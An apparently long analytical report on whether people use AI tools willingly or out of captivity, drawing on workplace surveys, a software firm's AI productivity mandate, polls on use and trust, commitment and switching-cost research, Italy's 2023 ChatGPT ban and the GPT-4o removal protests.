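Employees under pressure can also pretend to use AI. In Howdy's survey, 16 percent of respondents sometimes did so. PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, describes a survey of 1,000 full-time American employees made with the workforce analytics company Visier. In that survey, 48 percent exaggerated how much they used AI or how skilled they were with it. The two figures could both be accurate, because far more people will admit to exaggerating something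 than to making it up.

A month later, Hale (2026) reported in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them. The subject is so similar that the report may draw on the same Visier survey, but this is unconfirmed. It would be a mistake to count the November report as separate evidence without knowing which survey it used and who paid for it.

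Fewer workers may be pretending to know about AI in meetings. The share who told WalkMe they had done so fell from 45.2 percent in 2025 to 28.3 percent in 2026, as Lichtenberg reported. WalkMe's chief executive suspected that the drop reflected unearned confidence rather than progress.

Some people also hide their use. Among the Generation Z workers in WalkMe's 2025 survey, 28.4 percent exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5 percent downplayed it to others, Fortune reported. In an experiment by the software company Atlassian with 961 American knowledge workers, evaluators were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-visibility project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. A worker may therefore exaggerate her AI use to a boss who demands it and hide it from her colleagues, so we can't correct survey answers by assuming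 that everyone exaggerates.

Usage logs don't depend on staff reporting their use truthfully, but they can record pointless use. HR Insights Today, a newsletter, warns that counts of tokens and prompts can show activity but not its effect on the business. It links to an article on "tokenmaxxing", which, as the name suggests, means running up one's token count. If an employer publicly ranked staff by tokens used, someone could move up by requesting ten long reports and reading none, thereby using the system without relying on it.

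These surveys mostly come from companies that sell AI, training, recruitment or workforce software, and several of them benefit from a finding that staff need help. The surveys are good enough to show that performative use exists, but how common it is remains uncertain. National polls are a better source for that.

### A company that set out to double its output

Unlike the surveys, the study by He and colleagues draws on more than two years of records from one company, where management's order has a known date. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company, a mid-sized software firm, emailed its engineers with the goal of doubling productivity through AI within 12 months. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests (accepted changes to the code) per engineer per month. The target was for output, not for use of the tools, and developers chose when to start using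 AI and how much. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on tokens.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company had reached its target.

The number of pull requests doubled when developers were under orders to double it, so they may have inflated the count, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. These findings are good evidence against the crudest forms of gaming but, as He and colleagues acknowledge,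 don't show that the additional code was worth writing.

The researchers estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after she started using it, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept rising as she used AI more, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average increases after adoption of roughly 14 and 18 percent, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

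Output rose only about 10 percent at the date of the order, but the order may have had a larger effect than that suggests. If it pushed developers to adopt AI, its effect would appear in the months when each of them started, and the researchers' method would attribute it to adoption. Most developers started using Claude Code, one of the two tools, in the wave that followed the order. But Claude Code also became available at the company around then, so many might have tried it anyway, and we can't tell from these records how much of the use was due to the order.

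Average monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Growing trust may explain part of the rise in spending, and so may the approaching deadline. Claude Code was also new in July, and the developers' employer dropped the other tool, Cursor, in February, which presumably moved some work to Claude Code. Someone at an AI company who saw only the token figures could mistake the whole rise for growing trust.

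Low use is also hard to interpret. According to the logs, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never used either tool. Some may have firmly refused, while others may have used AI tools that the logs did not cover or left the company before the order. Developers who worked mainly on old code had less to gain, since AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones. The 12 percent increase was not statistically significant.

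The order also affected the people who had to check the code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

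In a laboratory, many researchers would interpret less checking as more trust. Here the reviewers could equally have had too much to check in the time available. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the reviewers may have been right to let more through, although many kinds of defect don't lead to a reversal. The company could learn more by giving some reviewers, chosen at random, half as many pull requests. If those reviewers started commenting again, lack of time would seem a more likely explanation for the silent approvals than trust.

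## Surveys that ask about use and trust together

Pollsters can ask people both whether they use AI and whether they trust it, while a company's logs record only what its staff did with it. Polls usually find that more people use AI than trust it. Other explanations fit this gap just as well as reluctance, the one many commentators give.

### Did trust fall?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March. Fifty-one percent had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 percent in April 2025. Interviewers also asked how much of the time "you think you can trust the information generated by AI". Three percent answered almost all of the time, 18 percent most of the time, 49 percent only some of the time and 27 percent hardly ever. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac,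 concluded that Americans were adopting AI "with deep hesitation, not deep trust".

The news site The Decoder ran the headline *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, but the article underneath correctly describes the trust figures as virtually unchanged. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 22 percent trusted AI information most or almost all of the time. In 2026 the figure was 21 percent, and that poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points.

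Other attitudes did get worse. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. But someone can fear for her job because she thinks AI works well, so these answers can't be used to measure trust in what it produces.

Trust did fall slightly on a different question, whether businesses will use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on its research with Bentley University, found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure dropped from 30 to 20 percent. The Gallup and Quinnipiac results don't conflict, because a person might believe what a chatbot tells her about tax law and still not trust her bank to use AI responsibly.

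*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, far more than expected a positive one. Yet 30 percent said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect harm, even though younger Americans use AI more.

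The Pew survey also provides some evidence against widespread forced use of chatbots. About half of adults never used a chatbot, and roughly seven in ten of them thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Their most common major reason was lack of interest. Many Americans can evidently still do without chatbots, though these findings reveal little about people whose employers require them.

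### Twenty-nine percent or thirty-three?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses (ADTmag, 2026). The press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (Stack Overflow, 2025), reports that 84 percent of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76 percent in 2024, and that 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31 percent.

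Two articles on the same survey give different figures for the share of developers who trusted AI. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29 percent, down from 40, while LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) gives 33 percent, down from 43.

The 29 and 33 percent figures probably come from the same question about accuracy. Three percent of developers "highly" trusted AI output, so 29 percent is most likely the share who "somewhat" trusted it, and 33 percent the total for both answers, after rounding. The 2024 figures, 40 and 43 percent, differ by a similar amount. If so, 33 percent of developers trusted AI's accuracy at all. About a fifth neither trusted nor distrusted it.

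Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) suggests that a neutral option added in 2025 explains part of the drop in trust. That seems doubtful, because in 2024, 43 percent of developers trusted AI and 31 percent distrusted it, so about a quarter were already in neither group.

The 2025 press release also reports that 75.3 percent of users "don't trust AI answers". This is the share who chose not trusting AI's answers as a reason when asked why they would still want another person's help if AI could do most coding tasks. The question was about when developers would turn to a colleague, so the figure doesn't measure their trust in AI in general.

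Stack Overflow changed the trust question in its *Developer Survey 2026*. The survey drew 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 covered trust in the output of AI tools or agents at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
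| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up every answer that begins with some kind of trust, got 87 percent, and called this a huge increase from 31 percent the year before. The comparison doesn't work because a developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could be counted in the 87 percent in 2026 without changing her mind, if she trusts output that she can check. The 31 percent also matches neither of the figures for 2025.

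The new question is still an improvement, because the programmer from the earlier examples can now choose an answer that fits her. But trust involves vulnerability, and little of that remains when people can easily check the AI's output, so many of the 48 percent may be describing reliance with checking rather than trust.

Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample of developers, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The survey's results are better for comparing groups of respondents than for estimating what all developers think.

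### Why the gap does not show reluctance

The people who use AI may not be the ones who distrust it. If half of a population uses and trusts AI and the other half does neither, a poll will find that 50 percent use it and 50 percent distrust it, even though nobody is using it reluctantly.

Quinnipiac's published tables break trust down by age, party, education, income and self-rated knowledge of AI, but not by use. The overall figures still show that many people use AI for research with limited trust in it. Only 21 percent of adults trusted AI information most or almost all of the time, and 4 percent didn't answer. Even if all of them had used AI for research, at least another 26 percent of adults, about half of the research users, must have done so while trusting it only some of the time or hardly ever.

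The same arithmetic gives a different result for stronger distrust. Twenty-seven percent of all respondents hardly ever trusted AI and 27 percent had never used it, so these could be the same people. But among respondents born between 1997 and 2008, 25 percent hardly ever trusted AI and only 16 percent had never used it. Allowing for the 1 percent who didn't answer about use, at least 8 percent of this age group had used AI but hardly ever trusted it.

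NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) compares trust across levels of AI use, which Quinnipiac's tables do not. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 1,090 American adults from 7 to 9 November 2025 and asked, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80 percent had some or a lot of trust, compared with 73 percent of weekly users, 56 percent of occasional users and 20 percent of those who never used it.

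Multiplying these shares by the size of each group gives rough estimates for the whole population. About 30 percent of adults had little or no trust in AI and never used it personally. Another 21 percent had little or no trust but used it anyway, mostly now and then. So about three-fifths of people with low trust didn't use AI personally. Only about 4 percent of adults had low trust and used it daily.

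Overall, 50 percent of NORC's respondents had some or a lot of trust in AI, while the usual summary of the Quinnipiac poll counts 21 percent as trusting it. The wording probably explains most of the difference. Someone who says she can trust AI "only some of the time" counts as distrustful in that summary, but might well tell NORC that she has "some trust".

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. This is plausible, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and one poll can't separate the two explanations. The link looks much stronger than Patton's average correlation of 0.15 from laboratory studies, perhaps because polls include people who avoid AI altogether, while experiments study people who have agreed to work with the system being tested. NORC also published trust figures only by personal use. Figures by use at work would be more relevant,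 since that is where people are most likely to be required to use AI.

**People may choose to use AI for tasks where trust hardly matters.** Fortune (2024) described a business owner in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never trust a chatbot with questions about the presidential election. A survey would count him as both a frequent user and someone who distrusts AI, even though he used it willingly.

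Developers also seem to be selective about where they use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it mainly to generate code in areas they know well, and only 20 percent to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72 percent of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on high-stakes matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

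**Users may check the output.** In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI to write software, 73.3 percent said they ran the code and checked what it did, and 66.4 percent said they traced its logic in their heads. Only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line before running it, so the programmer in the earlier examples is more careful than most. These figures are self-reported, and people can easily exaggerate how carefully they read.

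**Distrust of AI may not extend to one's own tool.** American voters have long given Congress poor ratings while re-electing their own representatives, and something similar may happen with AI. Some people who express distrust of AI may not be thinking about the product they use. "Information generated by AI" covers fake videos as well as chatbot answers, and 28 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. When Pew asked what technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, only about three in ten people named chatbots, and about one in ten thought of robots or science fiction.

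A poll could test these explanations by comparing answers from the same people. The last row of the table concerns reluctance itself.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it | Closest result above |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | Trust by frequency of use | NORC, for personal use only |
| Low-stakes tasks | Trust in AI for each task by use for that task | Stack Overflow on tasks, without trust |
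| Checking | Trust by how often the person checks, for similar tasks | Stack Overflow on trust in output that is easy to verify |
| Distrust of AI in general | Trust in AI by trust in the product the person uses most | None |
| Reluctance | Approval of one's own use by whether an employer requires it and whether the person would stop if free to | Stack Overflow on daily users' views of AI |

Stack Overflow found that 71 percent of daily users viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. Because the 2026 survey asked about AI at work, the other 29 percent of daily users are probably the best group in these polls to study for reluctant reliance, though some of them are neutral or unsure. Stack Overflow has promised to release the full data, which may let researchers see who these people are, but researchers would still need to find out why they use AI.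 Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, thinks people take up AI because they find it useful or convenient, or because others expect it of them. Of these reasons, only other people's expectations suggest captivity, and a question about trust can't measure how many users are responding to them.

### Wanting to stay and having to stay

Psychologists and marketing researchers have been asking why people stay for decades, first about jobs and then about products. In 1990 Natalie Allen and John Meyer published a set of questionnaires on employees' commitment to their organisation. Affective commitment means staying because one wants to, and continuance commitment means staying because leaving would cost too much or there is nowhere better to go. (They also measured a sense of obligation, normative commitment.)

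A typical affective item is "I really feel as if this organization's problems are my own". Continuance items include "I feel that I have too few options to consider leaving this organization". Respondents rate how much they agree with each statement, and an employee can score high on both scales or low on both.

In 2002, Meyer and colleagues combined results from 155 samples totalling about 50,000 employees. The table gives average correlations, adjusted for measurement error.

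| | Affective commitment | Continuance commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about leaving | −0.56 | −0.18 |
| Actually leaving | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Helping beyond the job's requirements | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Job performance | 0.16 | −0.07 |

Wanting to stay and having to stay were both only weakly related to whether employees left, and to a similar degree. The two groups differed most clearly in what they thought about and did while they stayed. Employees who wanted to stay did more than their jobs required, unlike those who had to stay. An employer who looked only at staff turnover would struggle to tell the two groups apart, and an AI company that looked only at retention would have the same problem with its users.

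A high continuance score together with a low affective score is a better sign of reluctance than a high continuance score alone. The programmer would find it hard to give up her coding assistant partly because she likes it. The continuance scale also mixes what a person would sacrifice by leaving with whether she has alternatives, as Gail McGee and Robert Ford argued in 1987 about an earlier version. An AI company could reduce the sacrifice by making stored conversations easy to export, but that wouldn't help someone whose employer permits only one product.

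In 1994 the marketing researchers Alan Dick and Kunal Basu drew a similar distinction. They classified customers by how often they buy again and by their relative attitude, meaning how favourably they see a product compared with its alternatives. They called frequent buying with a weak relative attitude spurious loyalty. The term covers the reluctant clerk, who would happily see his tool replaced, but also an indifferent shopper who always buys the nearest toothpaste because she thinks all brands are the same.

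In one respect, asking about relative attitude is more useful than asking about trust. The programmer's answer to a trust question makes her look reluctant, but if she thinks her assistant is better than any other and better than working alone, her answer to a question about relative attitude will correctly show that she isn't.

In 1995, Thomas Jones and Earl Sasser called customers who are dissatisfied but stay "hostages". They compared satisfaction and loyalty in five industries. In local telephone service, which was close to a monopoly at the time, even unhappy customers stayed. In the highly competitive car market, customers who were merely satisfied often bought another make next time. Jones and Sasser warned that hostages tend to complain and ask for special treatment, and leave quickly once a competitor appears.

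Studies of customers partly support the idea that the two kinds of commitment lead to different behaviour. Gordon Fullerton found in 2003 that customers who identified with a service provider were less inclined to switch and more willing to recommend it. Commitment based on switching costs and dependence had mixed effects, and can keep customers without making them willing to recommend the provider. Fullerton measured customers' intentions, which may differ from what they did.

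Recommendations seem more informative than retention, but complaints are harder to interpret. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that loyalty makes people more likely to speak up, since someone who cares about an organisation would rather improve it than leave. Angry bug reports could therefore come from people who feel stuck with a product or from its biggest fans. A company that recorded both complaints and recommendations could at least separate users who complain and recommend from those who only complain.

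Among the AI surveys above, Stack Overflow's comes closest to asking about commitment, because it asks which technologies people want to keep using. Its respondents used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at similar rates, but slightly more wanted to keep using Anthropic's. A count of users would not show that difference. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 64.9 percent of the 114 respondents to whom the question applied thought their spending on AI was worth it. Neither result shows whether people felt free to stop.

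Survey questions about AI could follow the same structure as Allen and Meyer's. One statement might be "I would be sorry to lose this assistant", and another "I could not keep up with my work without it, even if I wanted to stop". The programmer might agree with both, and the clerk only with the second. Researchers would need to test these statements on people whose circumstances they know, for example by checking whether staff who agree only with the second use the tool less once their employer stops requiring it.

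### Resigned to losing privacy

Privacy researchers have already encountered a gap much like the one between using AI and trusting it. People say they care about their personal data, then hand it over for a discount or a free app. Many marketers argued that consumers had considered the exchange and found it fair.

In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested that explanation by surveying about 1,500 American adults. They asked whether people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and whether they had come to accept that they had little control. Fifty-eight percent agreed with both statements, and the researchers classified them as resigned. People who knew more about how marketers use data were also more likely to accept a discount in exchange for theirs, so ignorance can't easily explain why people gave up their data.

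The method works because respondents report separately what they want and what they think they can get. Someone who agrees only that she has little control might not mind, and someone who agrees only that she wants control might believe she has it.

Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick heard similar views in focus groups with young American adults (*"What Can I Really Do?"*, 2016). Participants understood many of the risks and took some precautions, but thought privacy violations were inevitable. In 2019 Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage this resignation, for instance with privacy policies that are hard to understand. If they are right, a company can make its users more resigned while its usage figures stay the same or rise.

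Some AI users may be resigned about their privacy too. In Pew's survey, roughly seven in ten adults expected AI to make personal information less secure, and about half used chatbots, so at least a fifth must have used chatbots despite expecting this. They may be resigned, keep sensitive matters out of their chats, or think the benefits are worth the risk.

An employer could adapt the same pair of questions to AI by asking staff whether they would prefer to do their job without a particular tool and whether they have come to accept that they will have to use it. Answering yes to both would be a much better sign of reluctant reliance than a low trust score. It would not prove that staff would stop using the tool if they could, since people who wish for more privacy don't always change their settings when a company makes that easy. The employer could test this by following the survey with a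 real chance to opt out and seeing whether the staff who answered yes to both were the ones who took it.

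## Market evidence on why customers stay

Economists have long studied why customers keep buying the same thing, often by looking at what happened when leaving became easier or a price changed. These events show how people behave under different conditions, which survey respondents would have to imagine. Similar events have affected AI assistants, including a national ban and the removal of a popular model.

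### Liking a product or finding it hard to leave

People who bought a product last year are more likely than others to buy it this year. Perhaps they liked it all along and would choose it again from scratch. Economists call this heterogeneity, because it comes from lasting differences between people's tastes. Alternatively, the earlier purchase may itself make people buy the product again, which economists call state dependence. Switching costs are a common cause of state dependence, since only existing customers face them.

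In a simple model, a user stays with her product when

v(own) − v(rival) + s ≥ 0.

Here v is what a product is worth to the customer after she has paid for it, and s is the switching cost in the same units.

Suppose users stay with an assistant if the extra value they place on it over its rival, plus the switching cost, is above zero. One assistant has 100 users, of whom 60 value it 5 more than its rival and 40 value it 3 less. At a switching cost of 4, the sums are 9 and 1, so everyone stays. If the switching cost falls to 1, the sums are 6 and −2, so the 40 leave. A second assistant has 100 users who all value it 5 more than its rival, so it keeps all of them at either switching cost.

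| Switching cost | Users who stay with the first assistant | Users who stay with the second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 |

Both companies could report perfect retention at the higher cost, although 40 of the first company's users are captive.

Dissatisfied users might stay even if the cost of leaving drops slightly. If it fell from 4 to 3.5, the 40 dissatisfied users would still be 0.5 better off staying. A company that makes leaving slightly easier and sees no departures therefore can't conclude that its users are content.

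The rule also detects only captivity to one company's product. Competitive pressure from other users makes any good assistant more valuable, so it raises both v(own) and v(rival) and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The rule would therefore miss a freelancer who moves happily between three assistants but wishes that nobody had any of them.

### Health plans, orange juice and telephone numbers

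In a 2013 study, the economist Benjamin Handel compared new and existing employees at a large American firm. The firm had replaced its health insurance plans and made everybody choose again. Prices changed in later years, but existing employees stayed in the plan they had unless they switched. New employees had no plan to stay in, so their choices showed what people picked at current prices.

For some existing employees, one health plan became worse than another whatever their medical bills were. Only about 11 percent of them left the worse plan in the first year. Using a model, Handel estimated the average switching cost at roughly $2,000 a year, so a typical employee would stay unless another plan was better by about that much.

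This method assumes that new and existing employees have similar tastes after adjusting for factors such as age, income and health. The $2,000 also combines the trouble of changing plans with not noticing that a better one exists. The distinction matters for captivity because a reminder would be enough to free an inattentive employee.

An AI company could make the same comparison after a rival improved. If half of new customers chose the rival but only 5 percent of existing ones switched to it, inertia would be a likely explanation. But it would be harder to assume that new and existing customers have similar tastes, because someone who started using chatbots in the first year they were available is probably keener on technology than someone who started last month.

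Temporary discounts offer another way to separate the two explanations. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) studies American households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Suppose a household that usually buys brand A tries brand B during a sale. If only lasting tastes matter, it should return to its old habits once the price goes back up. If it now buys B more often than it used to, the purchase during the sale affected its later choices. This assumes that the household's tastes did not happen to shift at the same time as the sale.

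Dubé and colleagues found that their data fitted an explanation based on loyalty, in which buying a brand makes a household like it more, but not explanations based on search effort or learning about quality. This makes it harder to sort customers into satisfied and captive ones. A household that came to prefer a brand only because of a sale really does prefer it now, and no contract requires the household to keep buying it.

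Estimates of state dependence are fragile because researchers rarely know what customers bought before the records begin. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues used simulations and real shopping data to show that common shortcuts for handling this gap can bias the estimates by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5. An AI company has complete records of its own users but usually doesn't know which rival products they used first.

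Regulators can also lower switching costs directly. Since November 2003, Americans have been able to keep their mobile numbers when they change carriers. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) compared plans and market shares before and after the change. List prices fell by 5.4 percent on average, or about $130 over a two-year contract.

The market shares are more useful for understanding captivity. Verizon had the best service in the data and AT&T the worst, and they cut prices by almost the same percentage (5.6% and 5.7%). Verizon's share rose by 1.3 percentage points, averaged across metropolitan areas, while AT&T's fell by 4.2 points, more than a fifth of its share. Chen and colleagues conclude that some customers had tolerated poor service to keep their numbers. Before the rule, those customers would have counted towards AT&T's retention like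 any others.

Portability started in all the major markets at once, so the study had no comparable markets without it. Prices might have fallen in those months anyway. A general trend can't easily explain why two carriers with similar price cuts fared so differently, but AT&T may have lost some customers for reasons specific to the company. AT&T also kept most of its share. The customers who stayed may have been satisfied, or something other than their phone number may have held them, such as an early termination fee.

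*Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared countries over time and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching only where the transfer was fast, for example under five days. Slower transfers resemble the drop from 4 to 3.5 in the example above, where switching became easier but not by enough to change anyone's decision.

### What holds people to an AI assistant

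An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences becomes more useful to her over time, and a rival has to start without that memory. The memory is both a good feature and an obstacle to leaving, so it is hard to say whether it belongs under v or s in the rule. One way to find out is to let her take it to a rival. If she then leaves, it was acting as a switching cost.

European law partly provides for this. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have given a company. Regulators' guidance excludes data the company has inferred, so the right may cover a user's messages but not the profile an assistant has built from them. Even a complete file is little use if the next assistant can't read it, and Lyons's result suggests that a slow or awkward export would change few people's behaviour.

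*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites Engels's argument that a lack of data portability weakens customers' bargaining power when a service changes its price or terms. If that is right, an export tool could benefit people who never use it, because the company would know they could leave. Engels adds that the effect on competition depends on the structure of the market.

Organisations also have switching costs, even between models from the same company. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, when the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, business and education customers kept it for another seven weeks inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose). OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers temporary access to some older models to organisations whose "workflows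 rely on a previous model". OpenAI evidently expects some of these customers to need time to move. Changing to another company's product would presumably take longer, since staff would also have to rebuild the custom GPTs and perhaps negotiate a new contract.

An employee under such a contract can't leave on her own. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of the protests that followed GPT-4o's first removal, reproduces a post from a user who complained of being "stuck on a teams account" without the model. The employer may still renew the contract despite such complaints.

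Many of these obstacles matter less to people who multi-home, meaning that they use several competing products at once. Someone with two assistants open can put her next question to either with almost no effort, so her choice is fairly good evidence of which she prefers for that task. The evidence is weaker if only one assistant has stored information about her or if her employer pays for only one. Multi-homing also makes user totals harder to interpret, because the same person can be counted among both ChatGPT's weekly users and Gemini's monthly users.

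When users leave together in protest, the number who go shows how many objected strongly enough to accept the drawbacks of leaving, but someone who cancels over a company's politics may still think its product is the best available. People who stay may agree with the protest but find it harder to leave than those who already use several assistants, for example because they have two years of work stored in one.

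Whether people leave also depends on whether they believe they can take what they value with them. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on Soulmate, an AI companion app that shut down. Some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Others saw their companion as inseparable from the app and grieved as if it had died. Data portability could help only the first group.

### Outages and Italy's ban on ChatGPT

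An outage cuts off willing and unwilling users alike, at a time none of them chose. The provider learns little from it because everyone's use stops. A rival could learn more, because people who arrive within minutes probably already have an account there. Those who wait may be attached to the first assistant, forbidden by their employer to use another, or not in a hurry. An outage of a few hours is too short to show how much anyone needs the tool, since most people can catch up the next day.

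Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban after OpenAI responded to them. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reports that Italian developers complained online that they had lost "an essential part" of their daily routine.

Kreitmeir and Raschky tested whether the ban hurt programmers' work in Italy. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared each user's activity in the four working days after the ban with the same weekdays a week earlier, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other countries. This method assumes that, without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed as it did elsewhere.

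Experienced developers in Italy produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were roughly 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been slowing less experienced developers down on complex work because they struggled to find and correct its errors.

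*Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban. Some Italians may have kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's country. Counting them as having lost access makes the estimated effect smaller, so the true fall could be larger. Evasion alone can't explain why one study found a fall and the other found a rise among beginners, but the two may have used different samples and measures of output.

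We therefore can't tell for certain from the ban whether ChatGPT helped these developers. Chatbots were also much weaker in 2023, so neither estimate applies to current ones. But if Kreitmeir and Raschky are right, people can call a tool essential even when they get at least as much done without it for a few days.

VPN use, if it happened, is better evidence than the complaints of how much people wanted ChatGPT, because setting up a VPN takes some effort. Kreitmeir and Raschky call their evidence for increased VPN use tentative. We also can't tell from VPN use whether a developer loved ChatGPT or had promised work to a client and knew no other way to finish it on time. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, still worked in Italy, so developers who already used it lost less.

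### The removal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January, two weeks in advance, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Most users could not choose the model. If one user in 20 had a paid plan that allowed this, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could select it.

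GPT-4o was no longer the default, so even paying users had to select it themselves. Wu reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had selected. People who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support therefore got less of it. OpenAI's figure measures how many people still selected GPT-4o under these conditions, but not how many would have preferred it to the new default if both had been equally easy to use.

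Two studies of the protests suggest why people objected. One, by Lai, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it as a tool, for instance in a creative business. Around 6 percent did both.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them into categories. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and each could count towards two categories.

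| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

The first row covers over a third of these posts, but the share expressing trust in GPT-4o may be smaller, because Wu put emotional support, a sense of safety and grief over a lost relationship in the same category as trust. A user who wrote that she missed talking to the model every evening could be counted there even if she never believed its answers.

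Researchers disagree about what the protests meant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets them as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". This seems too simple, since people can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement is worse for what they do. In the table, many posts complained about the new model's responses or said that nothing else could do the same job, and 42 percent of the posts that mentioned style or quality also mentioned trust or the relationship.

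Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had acted. In Lai's sample, 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also contained demands about rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. The figure was 51.6 percent among posts with words such as "forced", though there were only 31 of them. No phrase counted towards both measures, but losing a choice and having rights ignored are closely related complaints, so some overlap is to be expected. Posts about loss of choice did not express significantly more grief than the others.

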